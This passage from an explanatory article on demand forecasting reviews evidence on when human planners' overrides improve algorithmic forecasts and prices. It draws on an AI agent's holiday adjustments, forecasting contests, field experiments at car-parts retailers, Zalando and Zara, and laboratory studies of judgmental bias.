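| 20 holiday days | 558 | 342 | 85 |
| 106 other days | 204 | 153 | 205 |
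| All 126 days | 260 | 183 | 186 |

The agent left most ordinary days alone, so on those days it was about as accurate as the TimesFM forecast it started from. On the holidays it made large changes, which removed most of the error there. This is how a good planner should override a forecast. But Prophet was accurate enough on ordinary days to have a slightly lower average error overall, so the agent's careful adjustments did not fully make up for a weaker system forecast.

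The agent had no private information in these tests, since Prophet also had the holiday dates and last year's sales. The agent's advantage was that it interpreted the data better. Prophet applied a fairly uniform holiday effect that didn't match the depth of the Spring Festival slump. A simple rule that copied last year's sales for the same holiday might have done nearly as well, but the researchers didn't test one. They also didn't compare the agent with human planners, who would almost certainly have considered the Spring Festival.

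Another test bears on whether an agent can notice that conditions have changed. Over three ordinary weeks in January 2026, the agent recorded how far actual sales differed from the system forecast. Sales were 2.5% above the forecast in the first week and 18.1% above it in the second. In the second week, the agent's error was 13.2% when it could consult its notes and 12.4% when it couldn't. In the third week, its error was 5.2% with the notes and 8.0% without them. Two weeks of comparisons on one air route are too few to show that the agent can tell a lasting change from noise.

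### Professional forecasters against bots

Forecasting contests give a broader comparison of how well people and AI systems interpret facts available to both. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a series in which AI bots and professional forecasters predict real events. The spring 2026 round had 173 bots and 297 scored questions.

In the next round, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

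Four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the previous round. Most bots were much weaker than the leaders, since a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12.08 points. A company that buys an ordinary forecasting bot may therefore not get forecasts as good as an expert's.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reached a similar conclusion about superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in its reply, *Not So Fast*, that the benchmark compares improving AI models with human forecasts collected only once, in 2024. This objection doesn't apply to Wilson's result, because the professionals competed in the same season as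 the bots.

Professionals who forecast elections or central bank decisions rarely have inside knowledge, so forecasting contests on these questions mainly test how well forecasters read public facts and how soon they notice news. Professionals now have only a small advantage over the best bots in these skills. A demand planner may have a larger advantage, because the planner can talk to customers and colleagues. But a planner who only reads the same news and sales figures as the software has less and less to add.

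### Facts that only await a data feed

Much of what planners know is private only because nobody has connected it to the model. Hoberg mentions local events, but a concert has a published date and venue. Zebra, which sells demand-planning software, lists concerts, sports games, factory closures and endorsements by social-media influencers among the factors that can affect sales at the pharmacy chain Walgreens. According to its marketing material, a forecast for one product might once have used three variables and can now use 50 or more. Someone also already records competitors' advertised prices and suppliers' shipping delays, and software can collect them.

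A data feed is useful only if the information arrives before the company has to order and is accurate enough to trust. It also has to be worth its cost. A shop beside a village green may sell out of lemonade at the annual fete, but having the manager enter the date once a year is probably cheaper than buying a calendar of every fete in the country.

Even when a conventional model is given a rare fact, it has almost no past cases from which to learn the fact's effects. The same problem kept broken legs out of the sociologist's equation. But a language model has learned from descriptions of many factory closures and injuries, and may recognise the consequences as readily as a person would. If an agent could read the doctor's report on Professor X, it could change the forecast that he would go to the cinema. A planner's advantage therefore depends less than it once did on knowing rare facts,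 and more on knowing facts that nobody has recorded where the software can find them.

### Facts that stay private

What people learn in conversation often stays private because nobody writes it down. A retailer's buyer may mention on the phone that the chain will stop stocking a product in spring. The salesperson who took the call then knows a decisive fact that isn't in any database, though a one-line note would make it available to an agent. The salesperson may do better to report the fact and let the software estimate its effect, since the manufacturers' planners were better at choosing which forecasts to raise than by how much. But a salesperson whose bonus depends on beating the forecast has little reason to report good news early.

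Companies keep other facts private on purpose. If managers plan to close a factory in June and have not told its workers, they can't simply enter the closure into the forecasting system, because everyone who sees the June forecast drop to zero will guess the reason. Someone who knows the plan may have to change the forecast later or keep a separate one. If the demand planner doesn't know the plan, neither the planner nor the model can allow for it. The same is true of a rival's secret price cut.

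Direct observation gives people facts that are too local or too short-lived for most data feeds. A store manager can see that a freezer has failed, that workmen have dug up the pavement outside, or that customers keep picking up a new product and putting it back. A sensor could report the freezer, but a company can't install one for everything a manager might notice. Many of these facts matter for only a few days, so they are most useful for short-term forecasts. Revilla and colleagues found little or no benefit from full human involvement in short-term forecasts, but their forecasters were supplying an online retailer and had no shop floor to observe.

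## Field experiments on overrides and profit

A company that keeps its system forecasts, final forecasts and actual sales can check whether its planners improved accuracy by comparing both forecasts with the same sales. It can't check their effect on profit this way, because profit depends on what the company did, and it acted on only one of the two forecasts. If a merchant keeps a slow-selling water pump on the shelf and it earns £60 in a year, the records don't show what the company would have earned without it.

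An experiment can measure how overrides affect profit by leaving to chance which ones take effect. Merchants override the software as usual, but the company follows them only in randomly chosen stores or for randomly chosen products. Any difference in profit larger than chance would explain is then due to the overrides. Simply comparing overridden products with the rest can mislead, because merchants choose which products to override. They may keep parts whose sales they expect to recover, and those parts might have earned more than average anyway.

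### Two experiments with car parts

Car parts are hard to stock. A car has about 30,000 of them, most of which don't fit other models, and a driver whose car won't start will go elsewhere if the shop has run out.

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment at an American car-parts retailer whose software flagged underperforming products for removal from stores. The software forecast demand for each part in each store from local car registrations, the weather and the part's sales history, among other data. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), the company's buyers vetoed more than half of its recommendations, keeping the products without putting anything in place of the blocked removals.

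For 12 months, the company ignored the buyers' decisions on each product in about 15% of stores, chosen at random, and followed them in the rest. The trial involved more than 30,000 products, but the main analysis covers only the roughly 4,400 that the software had flagged in at least 30 stores.

The overrides lowered profit by 5.77% on average. They raised it by more than 23% for growth-stage products, which were new to the market, but lowered it for mature and declining products, which made up the vast majority.

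The buyers' advantage with new parts probably came from information their suppliers gave them. While a car is under warranty, dealerships replace its parts with ones they buy directly from the manufacturers. The retailer therefore has little sales history for a new part, but the manufacturer already knows how fast it is selling. In interviews, Kesavan and Kushwaha learned that buyers and suppliers exchange this kind of information all the time.

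The second experiment, in Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele's *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (2025), involved 24 merchants at a spare-parts chain who could change a product's demand forecast before it went into an inventory algorithm. The company used the merchants' forecasts for one group of products and the original forecasts for the other. The two groups had similar margins, stock levels and suppliers beforehand. The researchers found that the merchants' changes raised profit by 4.92% on average.

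| | 2020 experiment | 2025 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| What merchants could override | Decisions to remove products from stores | Forecasts fed into an inventory algorithm |
| Products analysed | About 4,400 | 17,476 |
| What the company varied | Stores, within each product | Products |
| Average effect of overrides on profit | −5.77% | +4.92% |
| Growth products | More than 23% higher | Higher |
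| Older products | Lower | Higher for the best earners, no clear effect for the rest |

The merchants in the second experiment changed the forecasts for about 80% of established products, so they were not selective, but their changes were good. In the notation used earlier, the variance of *a* was 2,361 and its covariance with *d* was 2,065, so the best multiplier, *k*, was about 0.87, ignoring the small average shift in the forecasts. By comparison, the weight on the manufacturers' upward adjustments in the older company records was 0.45. The merchants' increases and cuts almost cancelled out, so they were not just correcting a general bias.

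### Why a less accurate forecast can earn more

Suppose a shop makes £40 on each alternator it sells and loses £10 on each one left over at the end of the quarter. Over four quarters, customers want 2, 4, 6 and 8 alternators, in an unpredictable order. The shop stocks the number it forecasts.

| Customers want | Profit with a forecast of 5 | Profit with a forecast of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | £50 | £30 |
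| 4 | £150 | £130 |
| 6 | £200 | £230 |
| 8 | £200 | £280 |
| **Total** | **£600** | **£670** |

The forecast of 5 is off by 2 units on average and the forecast of 7 by 2.5, but stocking 7 earns £70 more than stocking 5. A missed sale costs £40 and a leftover part costs £10, so the shop should stock another unit whenever the chance of selling it is above 10/(40 + 10), or 20%. The eighth alternator sells in one quarter out of four, so stocking 8 is best and earns £680.

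If an inventory algorithm already orders 8 when the forecast is 5, raising the forecast to 7 could lead it to order 10 and lower the profit to £600.

Accuracy and profit can also diverge because an average error usually counts every product equally. In the 2025 experiment, a tenth of the products had earned 62% of the previous year's margin. Kesavan and colleagues compared the squared errors of the forecasts with and without the merchants' changes, scaled by the number of stores under review:

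| Products | Error without merchants | Error with merchants |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | 5.98 | 2.35 |
| Established | 2.26 | 2.25 |
| Top half by margin earned | 2.55 | 1.81 |
| Bottom half by margin earned | 2.18 | 2.69 |
| Large suppliers | 1.64 | 1.49 |
| Small suppliers | 3.12 | 3.04 |

Only the improvements for growth products and for the top half by margin were statistically significant. Among established products, the merchants' forecasts tended to be better for those that earned the most and worse for those that earned little, so the gains and losses in accuracy roughly cancelled out in the average error even though profit rose. The profit gain was also clearly larger for products from large suppliers than for those from small ones, although the improvement in accuracy was about the same.

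About two-thirds of the total gain came from the 10% of products with the highest margins. The merchants' changes slightly reduced profit on some of the lowest-earning products. If the company had let merchants change only the forecasts for the top 30% of products, the gain would have been about 7% larger, and the merchants would have had far fewer forecasts to review.

Forecasts of similar accuracy can also lead to different decisions. In *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce*, Birr, Huelden and colleagues (2026) simulated an online shop in which software chose discounts using one of two forecasting models, whose errors were within 2% of each other. With the first model, the software predicted 7% more revenue than a perfect forecast would have brought in, but actual revenue was 11% below that benchmark. With the second, predicted revenue was 8% below the benchmark and actual revenue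 was 9% below it. Presumably the software had picked the discounts for which the first model's forecasts were too high. Long-term profit, which the software was trying to maximise, was almost the same with both models.

### What could explain the opposite results

The most obvious difference between the two experiments is what the merchants could change. A buyer who hears from a supplier that a new fuel pump is selling fast has learned about the pump in general, but not which stores will sell it. If merchants change the forecast, the algorithm can still determine where to stock the product, but if they veto a removal, they also overrule the software's information about the store.

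A small mistake in a forecast may do no harm, because it may not change what the algorithm orders, whereas a veto always changes the decision. Buyers could use vetoes only to keep products in stores, so those who were too attached to their products would have erred in the same direction every time. But the merchants in the second experiment could move forecasts both up and down.

People can go wrong when they overrule decisions directly. In another field experiment, *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), store managers put off orders that the software recommended and rushed to place orders that it didn't. Kawaguchi found in *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?* that workers in a vending-machine business were more willing to follow an algorithm that used their own forecasts. These findings make it plausible that changing an input is safer than overruling a decision, but the two car-parts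 experiments can't confirm it because they also differed in their software, products and possibly their merchants' motives.

The amount of sales history explains much of the variation within each experiment, since overrides did best on products in their growth stage in both. It doesn't explain why the average effect on profit was positive in one experiment and negative in the other. Only 521 of the 17,476 products in the second experiment were in their growth stage, and the merchants also raised profit on the better-earning half of the established products. In the first experiment, overrides of older products lost money.

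The results for new products also seem to contradict the experiment by Revilla and colleagues, in which full human involvement more than doubled the forecast error for new consumer goods. The forecasters in that experiment could consult colleagues about factories and marketing, but the car-parts buyers could talk to suppliers who had already seen how the same parts sold.

Kesavan and colleagues expected merchants to take more care over products that earned more, and the merchants did make larger changes to those forecasts. Higher margins alone could have produced a larger profit gain, because the same forecast improvement is worth more on a profitable product. But the merchants' forecasts for these products were also more accurate, which suggests that effort or knowledge contributed.

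A study of company records shows how other people's motives can make an override worse. *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance*, by Choi, Forker and colleagues in FM magazine, describes a car-parts retailer whose managers could override a model's choice of products for each store. They overrode the model about 48% of the time, and in 38% of all decisions they did so when they probably shouldn't have. They did better with new products and when demand was volatile.

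Some of the stores belonged to independent owners. The managers said these owners seemed more careful with cash and saw the model as a sales ploy. Managers overrode the model equally often for both kinds of store, but 37% of their overrides for independent stores were downward, compared with 7% for the company's own stores. These downward overrides often left out products that would probably have sold. As far as the study shows, the managers had no better information about the independent stores' customers, but they were under more pressure from the owners.

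Software quality matters too, because poor software leaves more for people to correct. Phillips, who studied car-loan prices with Simsek and van Ryzin, told Columbia Business School that local salespeople can add a lot of value when a company's prices are poorly set, but much less when it has used data to set them well. If the forecasts in the 2025 experiment were poor, the merchants' gain might disappear once the company improved them. Neither car-parts experiment can test this, because neither varied the software. To separate these explanations, a retailer would have to let some merchants veto decisions and others change forecasts, with the same products and software.

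### Discounts at Zalando

At Zalando, an online fashion retailer, algorithms set most prices, and category managers can override them with lower ones. The managers follow a small part of the product range closely and may notice a new fashion before it shows up in sales data. But they apply the same discount in every country, while the algorithms set prices separately for each country.

Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, ran two experiments in which Zalando blocked managers' discounts on randomly chosen groups of products. The first experiment lasted 15 days and covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries. The managers did not know that their discounts were being blocked. To limit the risk to the business, the experiment included only the less promising half of the discounts. The researchers ranked the discounts by comparing the profit margins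 that Zalando's software predicted at the manager's price and at the algorithm's price.

The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days and blocked every discount in the treatment group, regardless of ranking. Managers had proposed discounts for only about 7% of the product-country pairs, so the effect on the whole range was small and the change in profit was not statistically significant. The table shows the effect on the products managers had wanted to discount.

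| Discounts blocked | Price | Sales | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, less promising half | Up by about a third | −65% | +237% |
| Second experiment, all | Up by about 15% | −39% | −13% (not significant) |
| Second experiment, less promising half | Up by about 15% | −27% | +11% (not significant) |
| Second experiment, more promising half | Up by about 15% | −50% | −32% |

The 237% figure is less impressive than it looks, because some of the discounted products had been selling at a loss, and a percentage change from such a low base can be very large. Blocking discounts also left much more stock unsold. Fashion loses value quickly, so Zalando may have had to sell some of that stock at lower prices later, a cost that a 15-day experiment would not include.

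For the more promising half, profit fell by about a third without people's discounts. This is the best evidence here that people can improve on an algorithm's prices, but it is weaker evidence that they had private information. Zalando's software had predicted which discounts would do better, so at least some of the relevant information was already in the company's data.

Huelden and colleagues suggest that the algorithm could not choose some of these prices because of its safety limits, which include a maximum discount and a maximum change from week to week. Managers could exceed those limits. If their discounts worked because of this freedom, Zalando might have gained as much by relaxing the algorithm's limits when the predicted benefit was large.

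Zalando later built a new algorithm for sales events such as end-of-season sales. In 23 tests across 12 countries, Birr and colleagues compared it with the previous process, in which people modified an older system's discounts. The new algorithm earned about 6% more profit than that process, with a 95% interval from 0.8% to 11%, and revenue did not change significantly. The tests don't show whether the human changes had helped or harmed the older system, because the software changed at the same time.

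*Automating the B2B Salesperson* describes a pricing algorithm for business-to-business sales that copied each salesperson's past pricing and applied it consistently. In a field experiment and simulations, combining the algorithm with human pricing could earn more than using either alone.

### Why Zara's managers rejected price recommendations

The clothing chain Zara introduced software that recommended prices for its clearance sales. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, the software raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Zara then extended it to other countries but let managers overrule it. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) examined how often the managers did so and why.

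In the winter 2010 sales, managers followed the recommended price 61% of the time in countries where Zara owned the stores, and 46% of the time in countries with franchises. They often cut prices when the software recommended no change. The median recommended markdown for the week was zero, while the median markdown managers chose was about 20%.

Before the software was introduced, managers usually cut a price when the current rate of sales would leave stock unsold at the end of the clearance period, and they apparently kept to this rule afterwards. The chance that a manager would reject the recommendation rose by about one percentage point for each extra week the stock was likely to last. But the price that brings in the most revenue can leave some stock unsold. If a shop has 14 coats and can sell 10 at £50 or all 14 at £30, it earns £500 at the higher price and £420 at the lower one.

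Managers' pay rose with the revenue they generated, so a conflict of interest doesn't easily explain their choices. Stock was easier to see, because their weekly reports showed how much was left and how fast it was selling, and the new software displayed the same figures prominently.

Zara tried to correct this by changing what managers saw on screen. In 2011 it added a measure of the revenue each manager had achieved, which had no significant effect on how often franchise managers followed the recommendations. In 2012 it added each manager's result from the same week of the previous year for comparison. Franchise managers then followed the recommendations about 9.5 percentage points more often, relative to managers in the other countries. The increase was about 15 points among those who had followed them least, but those who had followed them most became slightly less likely to do so.

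Revenue performance also improved overall between 2010 and 2013. But Zara made each change everywhere at once, so Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca could not compare managers who had the new screen with similar managers who didn't. The 2008 pilot is better evidence that the software raised revenue, though it doesn't show whether a particular override was a mistake. The data don't record what managers knew, and a manager who knew that a local festival would fill the shops on Saturday may have been right to reject a markdown.

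## Whether people can tell exceptions from noise

Researchers can see where an override goes wrong more easily in a laboratory than in most company records, because in a laboratory they know what information each person had.

A good override takes four steps. Suppose a planner at a dairy forecasts how much milk local schools will order, and hears that the schools will close on Thursday for an election. The planner has to notice that the closure affects orders, check that the model doesn't already include it, judge which way and how far to move Thursday's forecast, and leave the other days' forecasts alone because nothing unusual is happening on them.

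If a planner gets each of the first three steps right 80% of the time, independently of the others, only about half of the exceptions end in a good adjustment (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51%). Adjusting ordinary forecasts needlessly can do even more harm, because they are so numerous that even a low rate of needless changes produces many false alarms.

Researchers know much less about how well people notice exceptions than about the other steps, because in most experiments they give participants the relevant facts. In practice people do miss some exceptions. For example, a few of the forecasts that the manufacturers' planners left unchanged turned out to be very far off.

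### Clinicians who saw the formula's answer

In "Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment" (*Science*, 1989), Dawes, Faust and Meehl considered clinicians who see a formula's conclusion and may overrule it. They concluded that these clinicians find too many exceptions, so their overrides introduce more errors than they correct.

The research behind this was limited. In one study, Leli and Filskov (1984) asked clinicians to identify progressive brain dysfunction from intelligence test results. A rule they derived from earlier patients correctly classified 83% of new patients.

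| Who made the diagnosis | Correct without the rule's answer | Correct with the rule's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced clinicians | 63% | 68% |
| Experienced clinicians | 58% | 75% |
| The rule alone | | 83% |

Seeing the rule's answer helped both groups, apparently to the extent that they relied on it, but both would have done better to accept it every time. Out of 100 patients, the rule was right on 83, and the experienced clinicians who had seen its answer were right on 75. Their overrides must therefore have introduced 8 more errors than they corrected. For the inexperienced clinicians, the difference was 15.

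The clinicians worked from the same test results that the rule used, so they had no chance to find a broken-leg exception. The study shows that they could not tell when their own judgment of that evidence was better than the rule's prediction. It does not show how they would have handled a decisive fact that was missing from the rule.

Later evidence comes from the YLS/CMI, a risk assessment for young offenders. Clinicians can move a young person into a higher or lower risk category than the score indicates, but are supposed to do so only in exceptional cases. They can also use facts from outside the assessment. Parent and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI*, report that earlier studies found these overrides made the assessment less accurate at predicting reoffending. Access to more facts evidently did not make the overrides accurate on balance, although a few may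 have been correct.

### Patterns in random series

People who forecast from a sales graph also tend to see a connection between one month's sales and the next when there is none, according to a review in Fildes, Goodwin and Onkal (2015), *Information use in supply chain forecasting*. They also add ups and downs to their own forecasts to make them resemble past sales. If sales have varied randomly around 100 units for two years, the best forecast is 100 every month, but people find it hard to leave that forecast alone because a flat line looks wrong next to the jagged sales history.

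For series without a trend, people's forecasts tend to fall between the latest figure and the long-run average. If sales are pure noise around a known average, putting a weight *w* on the latest figure and the rest on the average raises the mean squared error by *w*² times the variance of the noise. A weight of 0.4 raises it by 16%. The increase is modest in any one month, but it brings no benefit, and a planner who forecasts thousands of products this way adds error to all of them.

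*Judgemental forecasting in times of change* (O'Connor, Remus and Griggs, 1993) tested how well people forecast through sudden changes, when defenders of judgment can argue that people are most useful. It used ten artificial series, with five kinds of change at two levels of randomness. People did significantly worse than simple statistical models, both during the change and in the stable period that followed. They seemed to revise their forecasts in response to random movements, especially when the series was highly variable. Reacting to every movement should help a forecaster catch a real change quickly, but in this experiment it didn't help enough for people to match the models.

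A forecaster who never reacted to surprises would also do badly, so the right response depends on the series. The usual way to express it is as a weight on the latest error:

next forecast = last forecast + *α* × (actual sales − last forecast)

If *α* is 0, the forecaster ignores the error, and if it is 1, the forecaster treats the whole error as a lasting change. Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen tested how well people choose this weight in *Demand Forecasting Behavior* (2011). Their participants forecast artificial series that combined temporary shocks, which vanish after one period, with permanent ones, which move the level of sales for good. If *n* measures the size of the temporary shocks, *c* measures the size of the permanent ones and *W* is *c*²/*n*², the best weight is

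*α** = 2 / (1 + √(1 + 4/*W*))

With no permanent shocks, *W* is 0 and the best weight is 0. When permanent and temporary shocks are equally large, *W* is 1 and the best weight is 0.62. When permanent shocks are four times the size of temporary ones, *W* is 16 and the best weight is 0.94.

Teams at two American universities repeated the two most extreme conditions with 274 students (Katok and Hyndman, 2023, *Replication Report for "Demand Forecasting Behavior"*). The table gives the weight that participants put on the latest error.

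| Series | Best weight | Original study | Texas | Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable, temporary shocks only | 0 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Changing, large permanent shocks | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Suppose the forecast was 500 units and sales came in at 540. In the stable series, a forecaster should stay at 500, but the original participants' weight implies a move to about 516, so they overreacted to noise. In the changing series, a forecaster should move to about 538, but their weight implies only 528, so they underreacted to real change.

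Participants partly distinguished the stable series from the changing one, reacting about twice as strongly in the changing one, but they didn't adapt enough. This reduced their accuracy more in stable series. For a company with mostly steady demand, planners who overreact are therefore likely to be a bigger problem than planners who underreact.

In three experiments by Lim and O'Connor (1995), *Judgemental adjustment of initial forecasts*, people made a forecast, then saw a statistical one and could revise theirs. They gave their own forecast too much weight, and did so more as the experiment went on. Armstrong and Collopy (1998) report in *Integration of Statistical Methods and Judgment for Time Series Forecasting* that people persisted even when the researchers told them how reliable the statistical forecasts were and how inaccurate their own had been. Decision-support software did not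 solve the problem either.

This makes ignorance of the model's record an unlikely explanation. Participants may have found their own forecasts more convincing because they remembered the reasons for them, whereas the statistical forecast was just a number.

Adjusting a statistical forecast can sometimes help even when people have only the sales history. Armstrong and Collopy describe a 1992 experiment by Sanders in which judgmental revisions made statistical forecasts somewhat more accurate for series with little noise, especially when sales had jumped to a new level. A jump from 100 units to 150 is obvious when sales normally vary by 5, and a slow model may take several periods to catch up. When sales normally vary by 40, the same jump could be chance. In one study by Willemain, adjustments improved forecasts of artificial series, but in another they made no difference to forecasts of 24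 series from a forecasting competition.

### Using a past event to judge the next one

A planner who correctly spots an event still has to judge its effect. Goodwin and Fildes (1999), in *Judgmental forecasts of time series affected by special events*, asked people to forecast series with occasional events such as sales promotions. The researchers varied the noise, the complexity of the underlying pattern, how well the available information predicted an event's effect, and whether participants saw a statistical forecast.

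An ideal forecaster would accept the statistical forecast in ordinary periods and add the expected effect of the promotion to it in promotion periods. Participants instead changed the statistical forecasts in ordinary periods, when they were highly reliable, and ignored them in promotion periods, when they would have made an ideal baseline.

In promotion periods, people seemed to look for the most similar past promotion and copy its sales. This is a mistake if normal sales have changed since. Suppose a shop normally sold 200 jars of coffee a week, sold 300 during its last promotion, and now normally sells 260. Copying the last promotion gives a forecast of 300, but adding that promotion's 100 extra jars to the current 260 gives 360.

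When the series was very noisy, people no longer made even this use of past promotions, because random movements hid the promotions' effects. Noise can therefore lead people to react to meaningless movements and overlook past events that could have helped them.

### Stories that distract from an average

The last promotion is only one case, so a planner should usually give more weight to an average of many. Fildes and colleagues ran experiments to test whether people do this. The main experiment used data from 112 management students in Britain and Turkey. Each student played a forecaster at a supermarket supplier and adjusted the system forecasts for 12 products about to go on promotion. The system forecasts didn't account for promotions, but the researchers told the students that promotions raised sales by 50% on average.

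The students also saw 24 periods of past sales, which included one earlier promotion, and up to four statements about the coming one. One said that the company was spending more than £1 million, twice the usual amount, and another that it had failed to get a celebrity endorsement. The statements had no effect on the simulated sales, so the best simple policy was to raise every forecast by about 50%.

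The median increase was only 30%, and a quarter of the increases were above 50%. Before the experiment, the students' median guess for the typical effect of a promotion was 50%, so they didn't start with a low opinion of promotions. Many seem to have chosen a figure between the system forecast and the sales in the last promotion. If the system forecast is 200 and the last promotion sold 300, a forecast of 260 feels like a compromise but allows for an uplift of only 30%.

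Other things being equal, the students' forecasts were about 10% lower with four discouraging statements than with four encouraging ones. Even when encouraging and discouraging statements balanced, the forecasts were further from the 50% average than when there were no statements. Rewarding students for accuracy made no significant difference.

If some products consistently respond more to promotions than others, a planner has reason to move a product's forecast away from the overall average and towards its last result. Suppose products' typical uplifts differ with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, while the uplift for any one product varies from promotion to promotion with a standard deviation of 20. The best weight on a single past promotion is then 10² / (10² + 20²), or 0.2. If the average uplift across products is 50% and the product's last promotion raised sales by 80%, the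 best forecast is an uplift of 50 + 0.2 × 30, or 56%. A planner who forecasts 80% treats one noisy result as the product's true average.

The test is somewhat harsh on people who used the statements. A real promotion with twice the usual budget probably does sell more, and participants could not know that the researchers had set the effect of the extra budget to zero. Fildes and colleagues reply that participants had no evidence of how large the effect would be, and that some of the promotions behind the 50% average may also have had big budgets or celebrities. Overlooking that possibility is the mistake Oregon's admissions committee was prone to when it saw one applicant's special strength and forgot that other applicants had strengths too. A planner might reasonably go a little above 50% for the big budget, but the statement doesn't justify a guess of 90%.

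Participants may also have thought that entering 50% twelve times would look lazy, since the researchers had presumably invited them to do more. Fildes and colleagues accept this but point out that planners feel the same pressure at work.

### The same weight for every forecast

Trusting the model more makes sense when people have little or no useful private information, as in all these experiments, but it would be a mistake if they sometimes had a decisive fact. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2026) studies people who have such facts in some cases but not in others.

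In one model, sales depend on public features, which are available to both the algorithm and the person, and private features, which are available only to the person. The algorithm predicts sales from the public features better than the person does. The person should therefore depart from the algorithm's forecast when the private features matter and otherwise accept it.

Balakrishnan and colleagues suspected that people practise naive advice weighting. Someone who does this makes their own forecast, looks at the algorithm's and settles on a point between the two, giving the algorithm the same weight whether or not they have valuable private information.

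Suppose an algorithm forecasts that a camping shop will sell 100 tents and 100 lanterns next month. The manager knows that a scout group is about to buy 40 tents on top of normal sales, and so forecasts 140 tents. The manager also forecasts 140 lanterns, based on a good feeling rather than any special knowledge. If the algorithm's forecasts correctly reflect the publicly available data, the best forecasts are 140 tents and 100 lanterns.

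| Product | Algorithm | Manager | Best forecast | Equal weights | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tents | 100 | 140 | 140 | 120 | 20 too low |
| Lanterns | 100 | 140 | 100 | 120 | 20 too high |

The manager trusts the algorithm too much on tents and too little on lanterns. Choosing a different constant weight doesn't help. If the algorithm's weight is *w*, the forecast for tents is too low by 40*w* and the forecast for lanterns is too high by 40(1 − *w*), so the two errors always add up to 40 units. The manager can eliminate both errors only by giving the algorithm no weight on tents and full weight on lanterns.

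Someone checking the manager's record could easily miss the problem, because the manager gives the algorithm a sensible-looking weight of one half and the two errors cancel out, so the forecasts have no bias. Trusting the algorithm more would improve the lantern forecast but worsen the tent forecast.

The problem can be put more generally. Let *Q* be the effect of the private features, which the algorithm leaves out, and let *e* be the mistake the person makes in reading the public ones. If the algorithm makes no such mistake, its forecast is too low by *Q*, while the person's own forecast is too high by *e*. A weighted average of the two is then too high by

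(1 − *w*)*e* − *wQ*

A high weight on the algorithm removes most of the person's mistake but also most of the private information, while a low weight keeps most of both. When *Q* is 0, the best weight is 1, and as *Q* grows relative to *e*, the best weight falls towards 0.

Balakrishnan and colleagues ran an online experiment in which participants forecast demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. When private information was valuable for some products but not for others, participants tended towards giving the algorithm's predictions the same weight for every product, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

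Participants who had valuable private information for every product did use it. Giving the algorithm a constant weight causes less trouble then, because the person doesn't have to switch between following the algorithm and overriding it. This may help explain why the car-parts buyers did well with new parts, for which their suppliers regularly gave them useful information, and badly with old ones. The buyers could have been overriding the software in the same way for both.

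### Telling people what the model uses

People can't tell which of their facts the model lacks unless they know what it already includes. In a second experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues told participants which features the algorithm used. Participants' prediction error fell by 25%, even though they did not learn how the algorithm turned those features into a forecast.

Much of the mistake, then, came from not knowing what information the algorithm lacked. The camping-shop manager might see a list of the algorithm's inputs: past sales, prices, the season and the weather. The scouts aren't on the list, so the manager has a reason to change the forecast for tents. But if the manager's feeling about lanterns comes from the good weather, it adds nothing new, because the algorithm already uses the weather. Such a list could have helped planners at the European supermarket chain, who often adjusted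 for weather and discounts that were already in the forecast.

A third experiment encouraged participants to depart from the algorithm only on the basis of their private information, instead of averaging. This reduced prediction error by 34%. The two reductions come from separate experiments, so the difference between them only roughly indicates how much better the second remedy is.

Even when a person has a decisive fact, they can do better by adding its effect to the algorithm's forecast than by making a complete forecast of their own. Suppose the algorithm forecasts 100 tents and the manager forecasts 155. Of the 55 extra tents, 40 are for the scouts, and the other 15 come from overestimating the effect of a discount that the algorithm has already allowed for. A manager who rightly decides to trust their own judgment on tents will enter 155 and miss by 15. One who starts from the algorithm's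 100 and adds only the scouts' 40 will enter the correct figure of 140.

If the scouts have already bought some of their tents, the manager still has to avoid double counting. A list of the algorithm's features would show only that it uses past sales, so the manager would also have to find out who the buyers were.

The algorithm's forecast may also already include the average effect of private events. If scout groups buy 40 extra tents in one month out of ten, and nobody records which month, past sales will include an average of 4 extra tents a month. The forecast will include those 4, so the right adjustment is 36 in a month when the scouts are coming and −4 in a month when they certainly aren't. This correction is too small to matter for events as rare as broken legs, but it may matter for promotions.

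### When people do add something

Some studies found that people can judge the effects of an event well. *On Knowing When to Switch from Quantitative to Judgemental Forecasts* (1991) compared expert judgment with statistical methods on real business series. Judgment was better at estimating the start, size and duration of temporary changes, while statistical methods were better when nothing was changing. These results agree with the laboratory evidence about ordinary periods but contradict O'Connor and colleagues' findings on sudden changes. One possible reason is that changes in real business series have causes an expert may understand, such as a competitor's closure, while changes in artificial series have none.

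Useful information about causes also helped in the laboratory. Armstrong and Collopy describe another experiment by Lim and O'Connor in which people made a forecast, saw a statistical one and revised their own. The revisions improved accuracy, and did so more when people also had relevant information about what was driving sales. This experiment differs from the promotion experiments mainly in the quality of the information. In those, the statements about budgets and celebrities had no effect on simulated sales. People seem to use information whether or not it is relevant, so they benefit when most of what they get is relevant.

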